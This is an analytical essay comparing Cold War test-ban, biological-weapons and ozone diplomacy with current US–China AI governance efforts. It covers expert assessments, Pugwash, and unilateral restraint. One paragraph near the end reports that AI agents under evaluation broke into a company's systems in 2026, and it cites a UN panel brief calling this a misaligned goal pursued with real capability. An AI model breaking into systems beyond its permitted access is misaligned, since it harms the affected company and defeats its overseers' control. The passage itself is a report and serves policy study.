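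American seismologists had concluded that Rainier's signal was weaker than they had first estimated. A five-kiloton blast would therefore resemble a smaller earthquake than expected, and small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones. The Americans now thought that ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes could be mistaken for such a blast, and that Penney's network would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could not be distinguished from five-kiloton explosions. Only two of the eight underground tests in the series had produced data good enough for such estimates.

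Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, then calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavern might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. An official American panel put the likely reduction at about tenfold. When Hans Bethe and Latter presented the theory to a second expert group in Geneva in late 1959, Bethe thought the Russians "seemed stunned", since it implied that they might cheat on a massive scale. The group could not agree on a joint assessment and published separate Soviet, British and American views. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) finds that the group's scientists split along national lines over the instruments, the theories and the handling of data.

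Some of the American corrections were themselves badly wrong. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes each year would be in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was close to zero. The two sides also misjudged a threshold they had nearly agreed on. In March 1960 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, though it attached conditions that Washington disliked. To convert magnitude $m$ into yield $Y$ in kilotons, American experts apparently used

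$$m = 3.9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

which puts magnitude 4.75 at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the main Soviet test site gave $m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$, and there the same magnitude means only about 2.5 kilotons. Moscow had offered to accept a far tighter limit on itself than the Americans realised. A hint was available at the time, because the Soviets reported that 660 tons of ordinary explosive had produced a signal like that of a five-kiloton test in Nevada. Latter did not accept the report, saying that they had given no confirming details.

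By 1963 the dispute over a complete test ban had narrowed to the number of inspections and recording stations. At the 1962 Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested placing sealed automatic recorders, or "black boxes", on each side's territory, and the Soviet government took up the idea. But the United States wanted eight to ten inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets would allow two or three. The Americans thought seven recording stations might be enough, and the Soviets offered three. Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban. Britain and the United States already had a fallback, a draft treaty they had submitted in August 1962 that omitted underground tests. Jacobson and Stein (1966) note in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that it required no international controls. The 1963 treaty is nearly identical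 to that draft.

The conference was therefore a better guide to the treaty's contents than to its date. The treaty covers the environments where the experts of 1958 had found detection fairly easy, although explosions in space, which it also covers, remained hard to monitor. It leaves out underground tests, the issue that had divided the experts. Governments acted on that division only five years later, after Moscow changed its policy.

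Later in 1958, from 10 November to 18 December, experts from ten countries met in Geneva to discuss preventing surprise attack. The Western delegations wanted to compare methods of observation and inspection, while the Soviet side wanted to tie observation posts to troop cuts and limits on nuclear weapons in Germany. The two sides had not agreed on what question the experts should answer, and the conference recessed without a joint report. At the summer conference, by contrast, the Soviet delegation had dropped its political demand after two days. If the opening of expert talks is treated as a precursor signal, the two conferences look the same. They differ as signals only in that the summer conference produced a joint report, and even that report was followed by a much narrower treaty than its experts had in mind.

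### Pugwash and the Soviet change of mind on missile defence

The best-known claim for track two concerns the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Some American scientists had concluded in the early 1960s that missile defences would make both countries less safe. An opponent could overwhelm a defence cheaply by building more warheads, so a defence would speed up the arms race. It would also give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a defence copes better with retaliation from a damaged enemy than with a full attack. Von Hippel (1989) recounts in *Arms Control Physics* that American scientists argued this case in talks with Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty. Some of the talks took place in a smaller Soviet-American Disarmament Study group under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, one of the group's American members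 recalls meetings at the headquarters of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case that these talks changed Soviet policy, and was written with access to Moscow archives. Evangelista found that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Soviet participants had personal ties to the leadership. At a 1967 conference a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official opposed them, and the dispute came to the leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. Kubbig (1998) likewise credits Pugwash and the study group with a radical change in Moscow's position, but notes Pugwash's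 limits as a forum.

There is good evidence that scientists changed one another's minds, but it is much less clear whether they changed the Soviet government's, because historians have found very little direct evidence of what they told Soviet leaders. Some of the testimony also comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group as particularly valuable, but he wrote it to persuade his government to keep supporting Pugwash. In a 1980s letter described in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet ones. They also asked whether American scientists still opposed missile defence now that President Reagan had announced a new programme, so they had an interest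 in stressing the earlier agreement.

Soviet leaders could also have reached the same position without the scientists. American officials made the argument to them directly, as Robert McNamara did at the Glassboro summit of June 1967, where Premier Kosygin rejected it. That was three years after the scientists' talks, so any influence the talks had was slow. Soviet leaders also wanted an arms control success for its own sake, and may have decided that their engineers could not build effective defences, in which case they would have given up little by accepting a limit. If they still believed in the technology, the scientists' argument probably mattered a great deal. Nobody has established whether they did, and about even odds seem fair.

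The historian Benjamin Wilson argues that the scientists who championed arms control protected existing arsenals and institutions and shut out more radical change, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, highlights Wilson's account of a "doctrine of development without deployment", which kept weapons research funded. This criticism concerns the treaty's value. If it is right, scientific advice may predict agreements quite well because it steers governments towards limits they can easily accept.

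Personal links have worked more visibly in other cases. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who had been meeting American colleagues on arms control, travelled to Britain with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984 and became his close adviser. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three participants in those exchanges, describes another success. At an October 1991 workshop in Washington, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that Moscow dilute surplus bomb uranium and sell it as reactor fuel. From 1993 the resulting deal turned 500 tons of weapons uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations. But when Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, used two French contacts from Pugwash in 1967 to pass messages to Hanoi about ending the bombing of North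 Vietnam, the effort failed. Governments can also block such links. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation that went to Moscow in July 1963, asked to meet Soviet seismologists and was told that they were all out of town or unavailable.

The Pugwash conferences are of limited use for forecasting, mainly because they hardly ever stopped. They were under way before the treaties of 1963 and 1972 and also throughout the efforts that failed, so their mere existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Changes inside the meetings, such as officials starting to attend or a delegate abandoning the official line, would have been more informative, but outsiders rarely saw them. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the private nature of the conferences among the difficulties that still face historians.

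### Chen's statistical test

Chen's *Transnational Scientific Communities Facilitate Cooperation in the International Nuclear Regime* examines both states that cooperated and states that did not, whereas case studies of Pugwash tend to begin with a treaty that it is thought to have influenced. The data cover about 5,000 participants in Pugwash meetings and the bilateral and multilateral nuclear treaties between their countries, in five periods from 1957 to 2007. Chen treats them as a two-layer network in which states are linked if they cooperate through nuclear treaties, scientists are linked if they attended the same Pugwash activities, and each scientist is linked to their state.

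The method, an exponential random graph model, asks which local patterns would make the observed network likely:

$$\Pr(Y, \theta) = \kappa^{-1} \exp\{\theta' x(Y)\}$$

$Y$ is the network, $x(Y)$ counts the patterns in it, $\theta$ gives each pattern a weight, and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The pattern of interest is a closed square, in which two states share a treaty tie and a scientist from one has met a scientist from the other. A positive weight means that such squares occur more often than the rest of the model predicts. The model also controls for region, trade, nuclear weapons possession and the similarity of the states' general treaty commitments.

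Chen found the alignment in four of the five periods. In two, 1985 to 1990 and 1991 to 1999, states with open political systems drove it. That fits Chen's explanation that scientists at meetings learn which agreements are possible and tell the officials they can reach. But it lends little support to the most famous example, because the Soviet Union of the 1960s had a closed political system.

According to the study, scientists help governments cooperate, and governments decide how much contact their scientists may have. In the early 1960s, for example, the US State Department forbade advisers to its arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The study's periods are also long, one of them twenty years, so its results cannot show whether meetings usually came before or after treaties. They suggest that scientific and diplomatic ties go together,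 but do not show that one gives advance warning of the other.

### Ozone assessments and the Antarctic example

In 1977, three years before any government suggested an ozone convention, UNEP set up a standing body, the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, in which scientists from governments and international agencies reviewed the evidence together. The Vienna Convention followed about eight years later and the Montreal Protocol about ten years later. Estimates of future ozone loss fell during part of that period. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, would eventually destroy about 16.5 percent of the ozone layer. It lowered its estimate to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

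Governments still signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, since it committed them to little beyond research and cooperation. About 150 scientists from 11 countries then compiled the assessment that mattered most for binding limits, working in 1985 and 1986 under NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP and several other agencies. They reported that atmospheric concentrations of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years, and that steady emissions could thin the ozone layer by about 9 percent during the second half of the 21st century. Delegations no longer had to argue over competing national studies. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

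Test ban experts and ozone scientists both had to revise their numbers, but only the test ban talks broke down over the revisions. This was partly because a wrong estimate of seismic noise could let a rival test bombs in secret. A wrong estimate of ozone loss would harm all countries in much the same way, and no country could exploit it against another. The Montreal Protocol also requires regular new assessments, so a changed estimate leads to a review of the limits.

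Antarctica is the clearest example of scientific cooperation leading to a treaty. During the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, twelve countries operated stations there under an informal understanding that scientific work would not affect territorial claims. In May 1958 Eisenhower invited the other eleven to negotiate a treaty, and all twelve signed it on 1 December 1959, 29 months after the programme began. It froze the dispute over claims, banned military activity and guaranteed freedom of research. The scientists had shown that the arrangement worked, but the governments also had strong reasons of their own, since the rival claims were a nuisance and Washington wanted to keep the continent out of the Cold War. Cooperation led to a treaty in Antarctica, where the military stakes were low, but the same programme also gave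 the Soviet Union the occasion to launch Sputnik, which intensified the arms race.

### Whether experts lead governments or governments choose experts

Peter Haas, a political scientist, proposed a theory of this kind of influence in 1992. He defined an epistemic community as a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and about what policy should achieve, and whom governments consult when they are unsure. The theory depends on this uncertainty, because leaders who do not know how a problem works may not know what their own interests are. Experts who agree across borders can then give several governments the same understanding of the problem. Haas applied the theory to the ozone talks. Emanuel Adler applied it to missile defence, but in his version the community was American. Its members developed the theory of arms control, the American government chose their ideas as its basis for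 negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union.

One objection is that governments consult the experts who suit them, as they did during the test ban talks. Eisenhower created a science advisory committee in November 1957 whose members were more open to a ban than the weapons laboratories, so he could choose between their advice and that of Edward Teller, the ban's fiercest scientific opponent. When Kennedy took office, he replaced the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission with Glenn Seaborg, who was more favourable to a ban. A conference paper, *Science, Diplomacy and Nuclear Dealmaking* (2025), goes further and argues that technical claims about what can be verified let governments leave an unpopular political bargain unstated. The 1963 treaty fits this reading, because the difficulty of verifying a ban on underground tests suited people who wanted to go on testing. The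 Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continue on a large scale, and over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. In Adler's own account, the American government selects from the experts' ideas, and a president can choose only from the advice on offer. If experts had not made a case for a test ban or for limits on missile defence, a leader who wanted an agreement would have had less to propose. The views differ on whether experts can change the mind of a leader who does not want one. Haas's theory implies that a strong expert consensus should sometimes do so, but the record here offers few clear cases. The Soviet delegation's acceptance of the acoustic data in 1958 comes close, but it concerned a technical detail and a government that, in Scoville's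 judgement, already wanted an agreement.

If governments mostly choose their experts, a forecaster should watch whom they choose. An appointment like Seaborg's reflects government policy, is public and dated, and may come well before a treaty.

### Scientific assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report is one of three efforts that resemble these earlier ones. It grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025, but the report does not claim to represent the views of any of them. According to Bengio,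 the United States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve as individuals. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He argues that a panel loses its authority if it fails to balance the two.

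The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for policymakers to act. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. With capabilities changing this fast, a new set of measurements could reopen an agreed report, as happened in 1959.

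In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces a brief on the breach by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In Bengio's summary, three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief sets the incident against wider research and does not predict a severe loss of control. It is the closest thing yet to an international finding of fact about an AI accident. It appeared on 21 September, a day too late to have prompted Bessent's proposal to China for an alert system, though the breach itself may have contributed.

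The panel has since become part of a dispute over the UN's role. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance over American and European Union objections, with 79 states in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia proposed the draft, which supported the work of the panel and of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the Russian agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026, in Russian). In October China repeated its call for rules centred on the UN (Mills, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, 2026). Support for the panel's findings could now look like support for one side's preferred institution, which makes an American endorsement less likely whatever the findings are.

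The most substantive exchanges have taken place in unofficial, or track two, talks. Since October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Western and Chinese scientists, among them Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The public record does not show whether experts in either dialogue supplied the idea behind the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons.

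| Assessment | Who chose the experts | Result | Position of the rival governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | The governments | Joint report | Both accepted it; Washington reopened it in January 1959 |
| Ozone assessment, 1985–86 | NASA, UN bodies and other agencies | Scientific report | The American and European delegations both used it |
| International AI Safety Report | An independent chair, with government-nominated advisers | Report, two full editions so far | The United States declined to back the 2026 edition |
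| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | Preliminary report and a brief | The United States voted against the appointments; China favours UN-centred rules |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers | Joint statements | Neither government has adopted them |

None of the three AI efforts has produced findings that both the US and Chinese governments have endorsed. The closest they have come is the Bletchley declaration, a political statement that predates the second Trump administration. Counting the efforts as three separate signals is also misleading, because Bengio chairs one, co-chairs another and is a leading participant in the third. Much of the efforts' agreement therefore reflects a single network of scientists. That network fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community, but it lacks the access in Washington that Eisenhower's advisers had in 1958.

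The comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected from the official talks may be a closer counterpart to the Conference of Experts. If each government named its own specialists and they published a joint text, even one limited to definitions and test procedures, it would be the first shared technical finding on AI from the two countries that matter most. The choice of specialists would also show whether either government wanted an agreement.

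## Unilateral restraint

A government sometimes limits its own weapons or industry before any other government has agreed to do the same. This step is easy to notice but hard to interpret, because the government taking it usually wants publicity.

A government may restrain itself first to prove its good intentions, by making a sacrifice that a less serious government would avoid. It may hope that a rival will reciprocate, or it may be taking credit for giving up something it no longer wants. Governments usually act from a mix of these motives. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), which examines three American and Soviet cases for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds others, such as saving money, answering critics at home and dealing with a danger too urgent for talks.

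A rival that sees a government stop testing a weapon has to guess whether the government is sincere or only wants good publicity. Suppose that in some situation nine in ten sincere governments would stop, but only three in ten of those seeking publicity would. A halt then triples the odds that the government is sincere. But if the government has just finished a long series of tests, even an insincere one loses little by stopping, and perhaps eight in ten would. A halt then raises the odds by only an eighth. The political scientist James Fearon distinguishes between losses a government takes at once, for example by destroying a stockpile, and losses it would suffer later for breaking a public promise. The second kind depends on whether anyone at home can punish the government for breaking the promise.

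### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed the best-known plan for inviting a rival to reciprocate restraint, which he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that he told a Harvard student group that the great powers had become so used to answering each other's build-ups that they might answer reductions too. He published his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* in 1962.

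In Osgood's strategy, one side begins with a step small enough not to endanger its security but large enough to be hard to dismiss. It announces the step in advance as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, invites its rival to respond in some form, and then carries the step out. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be riskier. The steps should come from different fields (science, trade, law and culture as well as arms), and the rival should not be able to predict the next one. Osgood also wanted the initiator to continue for a considerable time even if the rival did nothing or a crisis broke out elsewhere. *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, as quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), compares the process to courtship, with each partner watching the other's moves.

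Showing that Osgood's scheme works takes more than two friendly acts in a row. The rival's step should be one it was not already planning and should require the rival to give something up, and the first side should then do more in response. Osgood's rule about persisting makes failure hard to establish, since a supporter can always say that the initiator gave up too soon. Bidgood's earlier article on the scheme reports the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the scheme ensures good behaviour once the stakes rise, which is when cheating brings the most gain. Bidgood also notes that Osgood's later version put much more weight on protecting the initiator from a rival that defects.

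Other critics doubted that governments would respond as Osgood expected. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, thought such steps had helped bring about the hotline and the test ban, but that their advocates overestimated how reasonably officials behave under stress. He also pointed out that workers in weapons factories had good reason to fear disarmament.

### The testing halt of 1958 to 1961

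In March 1958, after a large series of Soviet nuclear tests, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing. The United States and Britain kept testing that summer. Eisenhower suspended American tests when the test ban talks opened that autumn. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and then all three powers stopped for nearly three years. They had signed no agreement, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing.

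By 1961 there was strong pressure in Washington to resume nuclear testing. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Kennedy to test again if sixty days of negotiation brought no agreement, and a July poll found that Americans favoured resuming by more than two to one. A panel of scientists told Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have been testing secretly, that there was no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. Kennedy refused even to prepare for tests. According to Jacobson and Stein, he reasoned that an open society could not hide large preparations, so the United States would be blamed for testing before it had tested anything. American envoys offered to let Soviet or neutral experts inspect the American sites in exchange for the same access, but Moscow called the idea impractical.

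Moscow radio announced on 30 August 1961 that Soviet tests would resume, and the first explosion came two days later. Experts estimated that the series had taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or more. The Soviet government may not have made the final decision until shortly before the first test, but its engineers must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The halt had restricted the two sides unequally, because only the Soviet Union could prepare to break it without being observed.

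The collapse pushed the negotiations towards the treaty signed in 1963. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, with no international inspectors. Their main aim was to embarrass Moscow, and Khrushchev rejected the offer six days later. But it was the first time the Western powers had accepted that each country could police a partial ban with its own instruments. In late November the Soviet Union cited the offer when it proposed a ban in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, without international controls, together with an unmonitored halt to underground tests. The West refused because it wanted to be free to answer the Soviet tests. Each side had now rejected terms close to those of the 1963 treaty.

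### Kennedy's speech of June 1963

James Goodby drafted much of the American text. In interviews published by ADST, an oral history association for American diplomats, he recalled that his side wanted to know what inspectors would be allowed to do before it discussed the number of inspections. The Soviets would not say, and would not accept more than three. Because Kennedy listened to Macmillan more than to junior officials, Goodby sent his own ideas through the British embassy to Macmillan, who passed them to Kennedy.

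In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added that the pledge was no substitute for a binding treaty, according to CFR's *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Khrushchev later told the American envoy Averell Harriman that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Harriman reached Moscow in July with instructions to try for a complete test ban and fall back on a limited one. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, also asked for a non-aggression pact, which the Americans declined. The negotiators initialled the limited treaty on 25 July, and ministers signed it 56 days after the speech.

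In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of graduated reduction. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to producing strategic bombers, and the hotline agreement followed within another five days. The exchange had slowed by autumn, and Etzioni thought this was because it had worked too well. Moscow had begun making its own offers, which Washington had to match to avoid seeming to lose interest, while West Germany objected and an election year approached. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), by the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn, adds later matching steps on troops in Central Europe, defence budgets and the production of fissile material.

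The dates fit Etzioni's reading less well than they seem to. The Soviet government had accepted both the hotline and the July talks before it heard the pledge. Neither country had tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1962, so Kennedy was promising to continue an existing pause for as long as others did the same. The Soviet Union was also already shifting from bombers to missiles. It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book. Bidgood found it listed in two boxes of Kennedy's papers, with one copy sent by a man from Michigan, but this shows only that the book reached the White House. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of the scheme and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

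Goodby's account is more modest and probably closer to the truth. In his view, Khrushchev felt that the Americans had misled him over the three inspections, and Kennedy's public pledge showed him that he was now dealing with a president who could speak for the US government. The halt therefore made it easier to conclude a treaty that both leaders were already moving towards. An outsider who took the halt as a sign that a treaty was coming would have been right eight weeks early. The small exchanges afterwards are better evidence for Osgood's theory than the treaty is, because no one had negotiated them in advance.

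### Nixon and biological weapons

Nixon's renunciation resulted from a review that Kissinger began in May 1969. The president's science advisers reported that germ weapons acted slowly, stored badly and were too unpredictable to be much use in battle or in retaliation. The National Security Council agreed in November, but favoured keeping chemical weapons as a deterrent. Renouncing germ weapons meant giving up something that the US Army, after trials on land and at sea, believed it could use in a large-scale attack. But the United States had only a limited stock, could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and had an interest in discouraging a type of weapon that poorer countries could afford. The renunciation also eased some of the pressure on a government criticised at the United Nations and by its own scientists for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

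Bidgood and Revill found no sign that Washington discussed the step with Moscow beforehand. At the time, the Soviet Union was insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. American diplomats reported hints that this position was changing in August 1970. The Soviets proposed a draft on biological weapons alone in March 1971, and that August the two governments put forward identical texts. Worsening relations with China and the cost of the arms race had made Moscow more interested in agreements, and both governments seem to have treated this one as preparation for the more important talks on nuclear arms. The final treaty left out much of the British draft that Nixon had endorsed. It had no inspections and sent complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

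From the early 1970s the Soviet government built up a large secret weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The United States had kept its own promise publicly, destroying its stocks from July 1971 and inviting the Soviet health minister to a converted facility. A senior Russian academic later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. American restraint preceded the Soviet signature and may have helped bring it about, but it did not lead to Soviet compliance. Later attempts to add a verification protocol to the treaty failed.

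### The 1978 aerosol ban

In March 1978 American regulators announced a ban on nearly all uses of CFCs as propellants in spray cans, because of the threat to the ozone layer. The cost was manageable because many consumers had already stopped buying the sprays, and manufacturers could use cheap hydrocarbon gases or simple pumps instead. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar measures.

The European Community, home to most of the other big producers, did much less. In 1980 it agreed to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 percent from the 1976 level and to cap production capacity. Its factories were running well below capacity, so they could still increase production under the cap. When governments discussed binding limits a few years later, each side proposed a rule it already followed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on aerosol uses, and the Community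 proposed a worldwide cap on capacity. Binding limits on CFCs came only with the Montreal Protocol, nine and a half years after the American ban.

The ban probably also slowed further action at home, because it dealt with the most visible use while American consumption in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept rising. It was a poor sign that a treaty was near, since none came for most of a decade, but it was better evidence of what the United States would ask for in negotiations.

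### Gorbachev's testing moratorium

Gorbachev announced on 29 July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until January 1986, or longer if the United States joined. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times before ending it after an American test in February 1987. By then it had lasted about nineteen months, and the United States had carried out more than twenty tests.

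The initiative followed Osgood's rules fairly closely. It was public, it invited a response, it continued for a long time without one, and Gorbachev combined it with other proposals. Washington still read it as propaganda. Gorbachev had written to Reagan only the day before the announcement, and Jack Matlock, later ambassador in Moscow, took the short notice as the usual Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected. Reagan's staff then hurried out an invitation for Soviet experts to observe a Nevada test so they could announce it before Gorbachev's broadcast. Moscow dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

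A more courteous approach might not have changed the outcome. The Soviet Union had almost finished modernising its missiles, while the United States was in the middle of its own programme and needed to test. Some officials believed that the Soviets had carried out extra tests just before the halt, and Reagan told reporters that a joint moratorium would stop the United States from catching up. He was also determined to protect his missile defence programme, and Soviet planners did hope that limits on testing would constrain it. Officials also remembered 1961 and, according to Matlock, were determined "never to be taken in again".

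The moratorium helped to revive talks on testing. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and two testing treaties signed in the 1970s entered into force in 1990. Alan Collins argues that Gorbachev's persistence also wore down Western suspicion. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), a reply to Collins, accepts that Gorbachev's graduated steps helped to end the military conflict but not that they explain the end of the Cold War. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff found in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* that Gorbachev's coming to power was largely responsible for the better relations, which would make his initiatives mostly a symptom of the change of leader.

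Six years later Gorbachev did much the same thing, with a different result. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons whether or not Moscow followed. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and a new one-year halt to testing. The Soviet halt prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose an American one, which became law in October 1992. Bidgood and Revill report that the American halt was still in place in 2026.

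### When the other side follows

| Restraint | Cost to the side that moved first | What matching it would have cost the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing halt, 1958–61 | Higher for Washington, which could not prepare in secret | Low until Moscow wanted to test larger weapons | Collapsed; limited treaty 23 months later |
| Kennedy's atmospheric halt, 1963 | Low | Low | Treaty in 56 days |
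| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Fairly low | Low on paper, since nobody would inspect | Treaty in 28 months; Moscow violated it |
| US aerosol ban, 1978 | Fairly low | High for European producers | No limits for nine and a half years |
| Gorbachev's halt, 1985–87 | Rose with each extension | High, in the middle of a weapons programme | Not matched; talks resumed |
| Bush's nuclear cuts, 1991 | Low | Low, and it saved money | Matched in eight days; no treaty on short-range weapons |

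What the rival would lose by following explains the results better than what the first mover gave up, which does not separate the successes from the failures. By the end of his first halt, Gorbachev had given up the most of the six and got the weakest response, while Kennedy gave up almost nothing and had a treaty within two months. The theory of costly signals would predict the opposite. Gorbachev's two halts fared so differently because the United States had finished its modernisation by 1991 and had less to lose by following the second. Scharre and Lamberth similarly argue that a weapon's military value matters more than anything else to whether states want it controlled.

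A rival's willingness to match restraint is not enough to produce a treaty. In 1963 and 1969, the side exercising restraint had already endorsed a draft treaty. In 1991 there was no draft for short-range nuclear weapons, and the two governments made parallel cuts that neither has turned into law. India and Pakistan have not tested nuclear weapons since 1998, and they have no treaty on testing either. Restraint can replace an agreement as well as lead to one, so a forecaster who counts only signed treaties will record some lasting arrangements as false alarms.

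Bidgood and Revill draw eight lessons from three cases and warn against generalising. Six cases are not a much better basis for it. Their advice to try restraint when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation fits the table, and a newer case fits as well. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. Other governments have taken up the idea, and in 2025 Italy proposed considering it in a legally binding form, but Russia and China have reacted coldly.

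### AI companies that held something back

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders about two months to secure their software, and did not stop Anthropic from developing stronger models.

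The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one is still far better at hacking. In November Moonshot published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and other developers may be able to train the missing material back in. The episode still gives negotiators a rough estimate of how much capability a developer gives up through one kind of restraint.

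On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and told the US government first. Security researchers often delay publication so that others can repair a flaw before criminals exploit it. But the same knowledge can help an intelligence service, and officials in Beijing have little reason to see a secret shared with Washington as restraint.

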